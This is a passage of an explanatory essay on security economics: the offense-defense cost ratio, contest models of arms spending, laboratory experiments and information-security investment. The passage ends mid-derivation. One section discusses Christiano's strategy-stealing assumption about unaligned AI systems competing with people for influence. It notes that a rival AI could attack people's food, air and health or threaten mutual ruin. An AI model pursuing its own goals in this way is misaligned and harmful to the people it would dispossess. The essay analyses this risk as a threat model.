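# How the Balance Between Attack and Defense Sets Security Spending

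## What security spending and the offense-defense balance are

Security spending is what an owner pays to protect the rest of its property from theft, seizure or destruction. A warehouse company with $1 million a year to spend can put the money into shelving and forklifts, which help it earn revenue, or into guards and locks, which protect its goods but earn nothing. An actor's security share is the fraction of its resources that it spends on protecting the rest. If the company spends $100,000 on guards and locks, its security share is 10 percent. A state setting a defense budget and a hospital protecting its patient records face the same choice.

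In the formal economic model in *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995), owners divide their resources among production, offensive weapons for taking others' property, and fortifications to protect their own. The security of each owner's property depends on how everyone divides their resources. Many simpler economic models assume that property is safe.

How much the warehouse company has to spend depends on what it wants to achieve. Suppose that thieves spend $50,000 a year on robbing it, and that the company must spend $2 for each $1 of theirs to keep its goods safe. It then needs to spend $100,000 a year. The required share is the smallest security share that keeps a stated level of safety against a given attack, and here it is 10 percent. The company has to spend this much because of the threat of loss, not because a law requires it.

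The company may still decide to spend less. If $30,000 on better locks would cut its expected losses to $40,000 a year, locks and losses together would cost $70,000, less than the $100,000 needed to prevent all losses. The chosen share, the one that leaves the owner best off, would then be 3 percent, and the owner would accept some theft as a cost of business. An owner who could lose everything, such as a state facing conquest, has much less room to accept losses. A low security share is also poor evidence of safety, since an owner may spend little because it has given up on preventing some losses.

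### The balance as a ratio of costs

The $2-for-$1 figure in the warehouse example is an offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of taking or damaging something with the cost of protecting it, for a given attacker, target and aim. The idea comes from the study of war. George Quester's history *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) was an early book on the subject, and Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) calls it pioneering. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", named for the problem that steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make its neighbors less safe. Jervis argued, in Fearon's summary, that whatever makes offensive operations cheaper and more effective tends to make competition over security fiercer.

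Jervis said that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this definition into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces suited to attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or wait, given the forces both sides already have.

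Whether an arms race dies out depends partly on how much it costs to offset a rival's attacking forces. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of those forces with 50 cents. A rival adds $100 million of arms, and the state restores its safety with $50 million. If the state's new arms could also be used to attack, the rival answers with $25 million, and the replies keep shrinking until the two have added about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the replies grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and they end only when one side runs out of money or changes course. Jervis made this argument without these figures. He added that a state gives its rival no reason to reply if it can buy arms useful only for defense, a condition that matters as much as the cost ratio.

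In a crisis, if striking first gives an advantage, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbors has a reason to attack before they do. Jervis's main example was Europe before 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most decision makers that the next war would be short, with light losses for the winner. Defense budgets were high and rose sharply whenever a rival's did. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Governments had been arming for years based on a mistaken view of the balance, so beliefs about the balance can drive spending as much as the balance itself does.

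Critics complained that writers on the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition of it and no way to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favors defense, because the attacker must spend more relative to the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann also argued that the critics had exaggerated how hard the ratio is to measure.

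The cost ratio used from here on, written θ (theta), runs the opposite way. It is the number of units of defensive spending that one unit of attack spending offsets. Above 1 it favors offense and below 1 it favors defense. A balance of 3:1 on Glaser and Kaufmann's scale, where the attacker pays three times what the defender pays, is a θ of 1/3. This is the same quantity that Jervis's budget question asks for, and it leads directly to the required share. If an attacker spends A, and an owner with total resources R wants to offset all of it, then

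required share = θ × A / R.

For the warehouse, the required share is 2 × $50,000 / $1,000,000, or 10 percent. If better locks brought θ down to 0.5, the share would fall to 2.5 percent. If θ rose to 20, the company would have to spend its whole budget on guards, leaving nothing to run the warehouse. The required share also rises if the attacker gets richer or the owner gets poorer, even if θ stays the same.

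### Why there is no single balance

A field such as cyberattack or biological weapons does not have a single θ, though people often call such a field "offense-dominant" as if it did. An essay on the blog The Course Correct calls this assumption the most important misconception about the subject and uses three invented countries to show the problem. Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous, and Stateground has long coasts. The essay's ratios put the attacker's cost first, as Glaser and Kaufmann did, and the last column converts them to θ.

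| Attack | Attacker's cost : defender's cost | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland takes half of Nationplace | 3:1 | 1/3 |
| Countryland takes all of Nationplace | 1:1 | 1 |
| Countryland invades Stateground | 1:2 | 2 |
| Nationplace takes half of Countryland | 1:6 | 6 |

θ varies sixfold for the same Countryland army, depending on its objective. Mountains make half of Nationplace expensive to take. Attacking the whole country is relatively cheaper because Nationplace's population is too small to defend all of it. Strengthening the defense of one half might even tempt Countryland to invade the whole country. Stateground is more exposed to attack than Nationplace.

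The offense-defense balance can also shift as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks on software flaws. In both models, growing investment by the two sides favored offense when investment was low and defense once it was high enough. A θ estimated from small skirmishes may therefore be wrong for a large conflict between the same parties.

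The last row of the table is there because two rivals have a balance in each direction. Nationplace is cheap to defend, and it has also put its money into attacking forces, so Countryland must spend six times as much as Nationplace to keep Nationplace out. Whether the rivalry as a whole leans toward attack depends on both numbers. The usual way to combine them, which the essay credits to Glaser and Kaufmann, is to multiply them into a compound balance:

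3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2.

Here θ is 1/3 × 6 = 2, so the pair leans toward offense. Countryland must spend 3 to overcome each unit of Nationplace's defense and 6 to hold off each unit of Nationplace's offense. Nationplace therefore has the advantage in both attack and defense, but its advantage is twice as large in attack. Each country gets more from a unit of offense than from a unit of defense, relative to what the other must spend to counter it, even though the balance for Countryland's attack on Nationplace, taken alone, favors defense.

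The compound balance is only a rough guide, because it assumes that units of Nationplace's defense and offense are equally plentiful and leaves out what each side would gain or lose by fighting. The essay acknowledges that who attacks depends on game theory and context. The compound balance does show where a defensive investment would help. If Countryland fortified its border until Nationplace's attack cost as much as the defense against it, the 1:6 ratio would become 1:1 and the compound balance would become 3:1, which favors defense for both.

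Even that improvement could backfire once there is a third country. In the essay, Stateground secretly holds biological weapons but has never used them because an outbreak in Countryland might spread back to its own people. Countryland's new walls would make that spread less likely, and so make an attack less risky for Stateground. The walls would then lower θ against one neighbor but raise it against another. There is no accepted rule for combining these pairwise values into a balance for a whole system. The essay uses a geometric mean, which it presents as one of several options.

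### Why the share matters when nobody is conquered

The offense-defense balance affects security spending whether or not it makes war more likely, which is the question most writing on the balance addresses. In Grossman and Kim's model, all property can be fully secure with nobody buying offensive weapons, but whatever owners spend on the fortifications that keep it secure is still lost to production. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) makes a similar point about states, which need to spend only a little on arms to keep the peace when defense has a large advantage. In that paper's model, welfare falls and then rises again as the offensive advantage grows.

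Jervis uses the United States as an example of a country that could protect itself at low cost and without threatening others, because for most of its history it was hard to invade and largely self-sufficient. After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could secure its territory by military means without weakening the other's defenses, so protection became more expensive for both.

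Relative power can hide this cost, as an argument from AI safety shows. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue what people want, described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. He was considering a future in which some powerful AI systems are unaligned, meaning that they pursue their own goals at people's expense. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much. By influence he meant flexible influence, which its holder can later use for whatever ends it prefers. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99 percent of the world's resources, and with AI systems they can trust, should end up with roughly 99 percent of the influence. The name comes from the mathematics of board games, where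 one player can sometimes do at least as well as another by adopting the other's strategy.

Christiano drew on a result from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a total of one among the players, with no one receiving a negative share. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

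Suppose there are ten players and two of them form a hostile group. The other eight can split into four pairs, and each pair can independently copy the hostile pair's strategy. All five pairs then use the same strategy, and because the game is symmetric, each expects the same portion. The hostile pair therefore expects at most one fifth, and the other eight can expect at least four fifths. The eight can do this without understanding how the game works.

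The majority's guaranteed share is at most proportional to its size, as Taylor agreed when a commenter raised the point, and it can be less. If three of ten players are hostile, the other seven can form two copying groups of three with one player left over, and the proof guarantees them only two thirds of the total rather than seven tenths. A minority has no comparable guarantee, because in some games Taylor constructed, any majority can take nearly everything. Copying also requires knowing what the other side is doing, and Taylor noted that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Since a good move depends on a player's circumstances, the larger group would have to copy a way of turning circumstances into resources, which is harder to identify precisely than an action.

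Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some concern the difficulty of building trustworthy AI, and others directly concern security. A rival AI could attack people's food, air and health without having the same needs to protect. It could also threaten mutual ruin, which people who care about the outcome cannot easily do.

In Taylor's game, the players' portions always add up to one, so no action can use up part of what they are dividing. Guards, walls and patches do use up resources, even where copying works perfectly. Suppose people and their AI systems hold 80 units of resources and a rival group holds 20. If each side spends a tenth of what it has on protection, 72 and 18 units remain for other uses. If attack becomes so easy that each must spend half, 40 and 10 remain. The people hold four fifths in both cases, so strategy-stealing has succeeded, but the total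 left for other uses has fallen from 90 units to 50.

The example assumes that both sides spend the same share of their resources on security, which is generous to the people if they are harder to protect than machines. If the people needed half of their resources for protection and the rival needed only a tenth, the people would have 40 units left and the rival 18. The people's share of the remaining total would fall from 80 percent to about 69 percent.

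## Why rivals with equal power still spend heavily on arms

If two equally strong rivals both double their arms, neither is more likely to win than before, and both are poorer. They may still do it, because a side that didn't arm while the other did would be more likely to lose. Economists study this problem with contest models, in which each side chooses how much to spend on winning and cannot get the money back if it loses.

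### How spending turns into a chance of winning

At the center of a contest model is a contest success function, a formula that turns the spending of rivals into each one's chance of winning, or into its share of the prize. The most common version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study competition for political favors. If two rivals spend G1 and G2 on arms, the first one's chance of winning is

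p = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. When both sides spend the same amount, each has a 50 percent chance at any m. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 percent of the time at m = 0.5, 67 percent at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 2. If m is 0, spending makes no difference. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

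We can think of m as a measure of how little luck matters. In *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), a survey of the field, each side's performance in battle is its stock of weapons multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. For a suitable choice of random factor, the chance of winning follows the ratio form exactly, and a higher m means less randomness.

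The formula applies beyond war. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use it for lawsuits and lobbying, where rivals spend money on evidence and argument. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data on real conflicts, so the values of m below are illustrative.

### Fighting over a fixed prize

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100, with m = 1. If both spend the same amount and one then spends 1 percent more, its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents. The extra arms are worth buying if they cost less than that. Since 1 percent of $25 is 25 cents, each rival stops at $25. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither rival can do better by changing only its own spending.

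The same reasoning works for n equal rivals and a prize worth V. When all of them spend G, each has a chance of 1/n. Spending 1 percent more raises a rival's chance by m × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) percentage points. Setting the value of that gain equal to its cost gives

spending by each rival = m(n − 1)/n² × V,

total spending = m(n − 1)/n × V.

Two rivals at m = 1 therefore use up half of the $100 prize. Each spends $25 and expects to win $50, for a net gain of $25, whereas a peaceful split would have given each $50. Adding rivals lowers what each one spends but raises the total. With ten rivals, each spends only $9, but together they spend $90, and each comes out just $1 ahead.

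For m up to 1, these spending levels are the only equilibrium, as Corchón shows in *The theory of contests*. They remain an equilibrium up to m = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, the formula no longer describes an equilibrium, because each rival would spend more than it expects to win and would do better to spend nothing.

Under the ratio form, an unenforced agreement between the rivals to disarm will not hold. If neither side has any arms, the first side to buy a single rifle raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 100 percent.

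### When a side with no arms keeps something

The economist Jack Hirshleifer thought this result was a flaw in the ratio form, since peace and surrender do sometimes happen. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1))).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k plays a similar role to m. A lead of $20 to $10 is worth as much as a lead of $200 to $100 in the ratio form, and as much as a lead of $110 to $100 in the difference form. In the difference form, a side that spends nothing also keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer argued that this is often realistic, because even an unopposed conqueror has to pay to find and extract the spoils.

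In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. If neither side has arms, the first unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is worth one unit, the same as its cost, so neither side gains by arming, and peace is an equilibrium, as it would be for any smaller prize.

In Hirshleifer's second example, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66 on arms, while the other values it at 100 and surrenders, spending nothing. The side that surrenders still has a 6.7 percent chance of winning the prize, which is worth 6.7 units to it. Spending one unit on arms would raise that expected value by only about a quarter of a unit.

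Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fighting on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit better where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners tire. Under the difference form, however, measuring spending in cents instead of dollars changes the predicted chances of winning unless the analyst also rescales k. And when two sides value a large prize about equally, there is no equilibrium in which each spends a fixed amount, so each has to randomize its spending. Most later work uses the ratio form, as do the results below unless otherwise noted.

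### What people do in laboratory contests

Researchers have tested the fixed-prize prediction by paying people to play the game. In the first such experiment, in 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt put subjects in pairs, changed the pairs from round to round and offered a prize of $8. With m = 1, the predicted spending was $2 per subject. On average, subjects spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely between them.

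Later experiments have mostly had the same result. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent. Among the 28 studies, the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent, and in some of them the average subject lost money.

Overspending grows with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, subjects exceeded the equilibrium amount by 30 percent in contests between two, 61 percent in contests between four and 230 percent in contests between nine. In equilibrium the nine would have spent a combined 89 percent of the prize's value, but they spent almost three times its value.

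Part of the excess seems to come from mistakes. Sheremeta ran contests among four subjects for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium amount was 22.5 each. Subjects who received 60 units of experimental money spent 29.3 on average, and those who received 40 spent 21.0, close to the averages of 30 and 20 that random choices would have produced. The two studies in the review that found no significant excess had set low limits on spending. Sheremeta cautioned that a larger allowance also makes subjects richer, which might itself lead them to spend more.

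Wrong guesses about a rival's spending cannot explain the excess. In a two-person contest with a $100 prize and m = 1, the best reply to a rival who spends $25 is to spend $25 as well. If the rival spends more or less than that, the best reply is below $25. A subject who misjudged the rival but calculated correctly would therefore spend too little.

Some people also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked subjects to compete in one more round for a prize of zero, and told them they would have to pay whatever they spent. More than 40 percent still spent something. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

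The exact size of the excess is probably a poor guide to spending by armies or security departments, because it depends heavily on how much money the experimenters hand out. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) describes a further analysis of the same 30 experiments, in which the excess first rose and then fell as the allowance grew relative to the prize. The theory is better at predicting whether spending will rise or fall. Sheremeta (2018) reviewed the laboratory evidence and reported that most of these predictions hold up, including those about how spending responds to the incentives and the number of rivals. The evidence therefore supports using contest models to study what raises or lowers spending, and gives some reason to think that people will spend more than the models predict.

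### Fighting over what everyone produces

In a second kind of model, the rivals fight over their own output rather than a fixed prize, and that output shrinks as they arm. Trygve Haavelmo built an early version in 1954, but other economists largely ignored it. Hirshleifer developed the version that became standard.

Suppose each of n equal rivals has resources R. Each puts G into arms and the remaining R − G into production. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which they fight over or divide according to their strength. A rival that adds 1 percent to its arms gets a larger share of the pot but makes the pot smaller. It stops arming when the two effects cancel out. Its share grows by m(n − 1)/n percent, and the pot shrinks by G/(n(R − G)) percent. Setting these equal gives

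G/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

If all arms count as protection, G/R is each rival's security share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the share for two rivals, m/(m + 1), and the same steps give the result for any number of rivals.

| Number of rivals | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

Rivals with equal power spend a large share of their resources on arms because each bears only part of the cost. When one of ten rivals moves $1 from production to arms, the total output they compete for shrinks by $1, but the other nine together bear 90 cents of that loss.

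Each rival ends up with 1/n of what is left after arms spending. If two rivals have $100 each and m = 1, each spends $50 on arms, and together they produce $100, so each takes home $50. If they had both disarmed and split the output equally, each would have had $100. Ten such rivals would each spend 90 percent of their resources on arms and take home $10, even though none would make a net gain from the others.

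This equilibrium exists at any value of m, unlike the one in the fixed-prize contest. There, a rival could drop out and keep its money, but here a rival that drops out still adds all its output to the pot and gets none of it back. The assumption that all output goes into the pot is extreme. In reality, law and custom protect some property, which is one reason real security spending is far lower than in the model.

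Rivals with unequal resources can still end up with equal power. Suppose one has $120, the other has $80 and m = 1. In equilibrium each spends $50 on arms, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. Each then gets half the output, or $50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production and as much to gain by taking a share of the output, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into arms.

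The paradox has limits. With these figures, once m rises above 4, the poorer side has put all of its $80 into arms, while the richer side can still spend more and pull ahead. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the idea in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, using 24 experiments with 279 subjects. In their 2008 summary, *The Paradox of Power*, they wrote that poorer contenders often improve their relative position, and that the richer side gains relative to them only when decisiveness is high enough.

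Being more productive can be a disadvantage. Suppose two rivals have the same resources, but one produces twice as much from each unit it does not spend on arms. The more productive rival gives up more output for each unit it spends on arms, so it spends less on them. At m = 1, the less productive rival ends up with 59 percent of everything the two produce.

### When armed order breaks down

So far the rivals have fought once, with resources they already held. If the winner of one fight can use its gains in the next, a small lead may grow until one side controls everything. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when rivals can keep and defend their own resources with no ruler above them. He called this situation anarchy and regarded it as a kind of order rather than chaos. The opening examples in the 2009 book chapter version include struggles between states, gang wars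 in Chicago during Prohibition, miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough that each addition to a side's fighting effort gains it much less than the one before. To see why, suppose two sides hold 60 percent and 40 percent of the land, each spends the same fraction of its land's yield on arms, and the ratio form determines how they divide the land after each fight. At m = 0.5, the larger side's share falls to 55 percent after one fight and about 53 percent after two, so the two can remain rivals indefinitely. At m = 2, its share rises to 69 percent, then 84 percent, then 96 percent, so it soon rules the other side.

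His other condition is that incomes must stay above what the participants need to survive. If rivals have resources of $100 each, m = 1, and they fight over everything they produce, each keeps $50 when there are two of them, $33 when there are three and $25 when there are four. If survival costs $30, the arrangement can support three rivals but not four, even though each of the four would have had $100 without the arms. Poorer land or a higher m would lower the limit.

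If either condition fails, Hirshleifer expected anarchy to give way to a more organized system, such as a hierarchy, or to a formless state he called "amorphy". A ruler who could stop the fighting would free the resources used for arms, but might keep much of the gain.

### What happens when everyone's weapons improve

If an invention makes every weapon twice as effective for the same price, the doubling appears in every term of the ratio form and cancels out. Two rivals at m = 1 who fight over all their output still put half of their resources into arms. Weapons could become far more powerful over a century with no change in the share of income spent on them, as long as every side benefited equally and the extra power destroyed nothing of value.

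An invention that raises m, by contrast, leads rivals to spend more on arms. If better sensors and communications made fighting depend much less on luck and raised m from 1 to 2, the same two rivals would put two thirds of their resources into arms, even if weapons had not become more powerful on average. How powerful weapons have become is therefore a poor guide to what rivals will spend on them. It matters more whether a small lead has become more valuable.

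The result for equal improvements depends on the ratio form. In the difference form, doubling the effectiveness of everyone's weapons is the same as doubling k. In Hirshleifer's example of peace, k would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and the largest prize over which two rivals could stay unarmed would fall from 100 to 50, so an invention that helped both sides equally could start an arms race.

In all of these models, the same arms serve for both attack and defense, so the models cannot represent an invention that raises the cost ratio θ by making theft cheaper while the price of a good lock stays the same.

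## How the cost of attack sets what an owner spends on defense

Many security tools are useful only for defense, like a door lock, or only for attack, like a burglar's crowbar. The simplest way to study such tools is to consider one owner who can only defend and one attacker who can only attack.

The owner holds a prize worth V and spends D on defense. The attacker spends A on trying to take it. The owner keeps a share

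D / (D + θA)

of the prize, and the attacker gets the rest. This is the ratio form of the contest success function with m = 1, except that each dollar of attack counts for as much as θ dollars of defense. If θ is 2, then $10 of attack and $20 of defense leave each side with half. For a side that cares only about its average result, half the prize is worth the same as an even chance of getting all of it.

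### Holding out against a fixed attack

Suppose the attacker spends the same amount whatever the owner does. An owner who wants to keep a fraction p of the prize must then spend

D = θA × p/(1 − p).

For any given level of safety, the required share therefore still rises in step with θ.

Defense spending also depends on how safe the owner wants to be. Against $1 of attack at θ = 1, keeping half the prize takes $1 of defense, keeping 90 percent takes $9 and keeping 99 percent takes $99. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore costs ten times as much as reaching 90 percent. In the warehouse example, the $2-for-$1 figure already included the level of safety that the company wanted. Here θ is the defense spending per dollar of attack needed to keep half the prize, and keeping a larger share p takes p/(1 − p) times that amount.

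### When both sides choose at once

An attacker who is after money will not spend a fixed amount. Suppose the prize is worth V to both sides, and each decides what to spend without seeing the other's choice. If either side spends 1 percent more, about p(1 − p) percent of the prize changes hands, and the amount is the same whichever side does it. As in the contest between equal rivals, each side stops where another 1 percent would cost as much as it gains, so both spend p(1 − p)V. With equal spending the owner keeps 1/(1 + θ) of the prize, so

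spending by each side = θV / (1 + θ)².

For a prize of $100, this gives:

| θ | Each side spends | Owner keeps | Owner keeps, less its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $16 | $80 | $64 |
| 1 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 4 | $16 | $20 | $4 |

Spending peaks at θ = 1, because an extra dollar changes the outcome most when the sides are evenly matched. At θ = 1/4 the attacker has little chance of success and spends less, so the owner can spend less too. At θ = 4 the owner has little chance of success. If the attacker kept spending $25 as θ rose from 1 to 4, the owner would have to spend $100, the whole value of the prize, to keep half of it. Instead, the owner cuts its spending to $16 and loses $80 of the prize.

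So the chosen share can fall while the required share rises. The owner's position gets worse with each row of the table, from $64 to $25 to $4, even though it spends the same amount in the first and last rows.

Stolen goods are often worth less to the thief than to the owner. If a thief can resell them for a quarter of their value to the owner, the thief spends a quarter of what the owner does. The owner then spends and keeps the same amounts as it would if θ were a quarter as large. An attacker who gains more from the damage than the owner loses has the same effect as a higher θ.

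In this model, theft moves property without destroying it. The two sides together have $68 left after their spending at θ = 1/4, $50 at θ = 1 and $68 at θ = 4. This fall and rise resembles the pattern Trager and his co-authors found in their model of two states, which extends an earlier one by Fearon. The owner doesn't benefit from the rise, because the attacker gets $64 of the $68 at θ = 4.

### When the owner builds its defenses first

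An owner usually builds a wall before the attack, and the attacker can inspect it before deciding what to do. Suppose the owner has spent D on defense. The attacker's first dollar then wins a fraction θ/D of the prize, which is worth θV/D. If D equals θV, the first dollar returns exactly one dollar and later dollars return less, so the attacker has nothing to gain by attacking. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail.

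An owner who spends less than θV will face an attack. The attacker's best reply leaves the owner with a share of √(D/θV), so the owner's gain after paying for its defenses is

√(VD/θ) − D.

The owner's net payoff is largest when defense spending D is V/(4θ). Spending θV is enough to stop the attack altogether. If θ is 1/2 or less, V/(4θ) is at least θV, so the owner spends only θV and keeps the whole prize. If θ is above 1/2, stopping the attack altogether costs more than it is worth, so the owner spends V/(4θ) and keeps 1/(2θ) of the prize.

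| θ | Owner spends | Attacker spends | Owner keeps | Owner keeps, less its spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 | $0 | $100 | $90 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| 1 | $25 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $18.75 | $25 | $12.50 |

Defense is most expensive at θ = 0.5, where the owner spends half the value of its property and nobody attacks. Someone who looked only at the record of attacks might think the owner was wasting its money.

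Low spending is just as easy to misread. An owner who spends $12.50 to protect $100 may be facing a θ of 0.125 and losing nothing, or a θ of 2 and losing $75. Either the owner's losses or its response to cheaper attacks would distinguish the two cases. If θ rose by a tenth, the owner at 0.125 would spend a tenth more, while the owner at 2, who had largely given up on defense, would spend about 9 percent less.

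The owner does better if it chooses its defenses first. At θ = 0.5 it ends up with $50, compared with about $44 when both sides choose at once. But it gains this only if the attacker can see the defenses and the owner cannot easily remove them. Once an attacker has decided not to attack, the owner would save money by dismissing its guards, and an attacker who expects that will attack anyway. A stone wall is more convincing than guards because it is harder to remove. Secret defenses may stop an attack that has already begun, but they do not discourage anyone from trying.

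The spending also has to continue for as long as the threat does. Herschel Grossman, who co-wrote *Swords or Plowshares?*, later asked why peaceful settlements of territorial disputes rarely leave the border unfortified. He started from the premise that a peaceful settlement is possible only if each state expects to do better from it than from war and the states' promises not to attack are credible. One factor he examined was that fortifications tend to wear out or become obsolete, so states must keep paying to maintain or replace them.

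### When the owner has to produce what it protects

The model by Grossman and Kim, with its separate weapons and fortifications, brings in production as well. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the general formula that Grossman and Kim used to tell offense from defense, in which a weight φ (phi), between 0 and 1, favors one side:

owner's share = φD / (φD + (1 − φ)A).

This is the formula used above, with θ equal to (1 − φ)/φ. If φ is 0.8, the owner keeps 80 percent when both sides spend the same, and θ is 1/4.

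Grossman and Kim concentrated on the case in which nobody buys weapons, which they called a nonaggressive equilibrium. For this to happen, each side's fortifications must be strong enough that the other's first unit of weapons would win less than it would have earned in production. A one-sided version shows what that requires. Suppose an owner has resources of $100, spends D on fortifications and produces goods with the rest, so an attacker can take only what the owner produces. The attacker's first dollar wins θ(100 − D)/D, and attack stops paying once

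D = 100 × θ/(1 + θ).

Full deterrence costs the owner about $9 at θ = 0.1 and $50 at θ = 1. It is the owner's best choice up to θ = 1, so there is peace at higher values of θ than with a fixed prize.

Above θ = 1, the owner continues to spend $50 on defense rather than cutting back, and keeps a share of 1/√θ of what it produces. At θ = 4, it spends $50 on defense, produces $50 worth of goods and loses half of them. In the fixed-prize model, the thief couldn't reach money the owner didn't spend on defense. Here the owner uses that money to produce more goods, which the thief can take a share of, so the owner saves less by giving up on defense.

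Owners who concede losses to attackers therefore spend little on security only if they have somewhere safe to put the money. A farmer whose whole harvest is exposed may spend heavily on guards and still lose much of the crop.

### Producers and predators in the laboratory

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a model of this kind with students at the University of Pittsburgh. Ten subjects played together for 30 rounds. In each round, every subject chose whether to be a producer or a predator, under the neutral labels "Type A" and "Type B". Producers divided their time between production and defense, and predators earned only what they took from producers. The producers as a group kept a share D/(D + θP) of their output, where D was the time they spent on defense for each hour of production, and P was the number of predators per producer.

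Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4, which made predation very effective. If all ten subjects had produced and spent no time on defense, each would have earned $6 a round. If one had switched to predation while the other nine stayed undefended, that subject would have earned $54.

A predator earned θ/D times as much as a producer, so predators earned less than producers only if D was above 3.4. This required producers to spend more than 77 percent of their time on defense, or 80 percent in the experiment, because subjects chose in steps of 10 percentage points. But a producer who takes the number of predators as given has no reason to spend that much time on defense. The predicted outcome was seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70 percent of their time on defense. Predators would earn $0.60 a round and producers $0.41.

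Duffy and Kim ran three sessions like this. In three more, an eleventh subject, whom they treated as a government, set the level of defense for all producers and announced it before the other ten chose their roles. This subject earned the same as a producer. The prediction was 80 percent defense, no predators, and $1.20 a round for everyone.

| Last ten rounds | Time on defense, predicted | Time on defense, observed | Predators, predicted | Predators, observed |
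|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government | 70% | 56% | 7 | 7.5 |
| Government | 80% | 79% | 0 | 0.6 |

Results varied widely among the sessions without a government, which the averages don't show. In two sessions, producers spent about 70 percent of their time on defense by the end, as predicted. In the third, they spent only 29 percent, and an average of 8.5 of the ten subjects chose predation. Twice in that session all ten chose it, so nobody produced anything.

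The subjects who played the government took about ten rounds on average to settle on 80 percent. Each of them later tried 70 percent, hoping that everyone would keep producing and that they could cut defense further. The number of predators jumped to between four and eight. When deterrence is barely sufficient, a small and visible cut in defense can lead to a large attack.

The experiment had only six sessions, all with the same θ, so it cannot show how defense responds when attack gets easier. Duffy and Kim describe an experiment by Carter and Anderton (2001) that did vary the effectiveness of predation, with the defender moving first as in Grossman and Kim's model, and the amount of predation changed with its effectiveness. It is also unclear why the government helped. It may have solved a coordination problem, or it may have stopped producers from relying on each other's defenses. Duffy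 and Kim suggested separating these explanations by testing a government that could only give advice.

### The 37 percent rule for a fixed threat

Companies that protect computer data often use a simpler model, in which no attacker reacts to what they do. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A set of data has a probability v of being breached, and a breach would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb called the security breach probability function.

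The model rests on a few assumptions about how security spending affects the probability of a breach. Data that nobody can breach stay safe regardless of spending, and if the company spends nothing, the probability of a breach doesn't change. Each extra dollar lowers that probability, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money, the company can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero. Under these assumptions, the company should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

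For two broad families of breach function, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. In one of these families, each dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. Suppose that the expected loss is $1 million and that the first dollar of security prevents x dollars of it. After the company has spent z million dollars, the remaining expected loss is e^(−xz) million and the next dollar prevents x × e^(−xz) dollars. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

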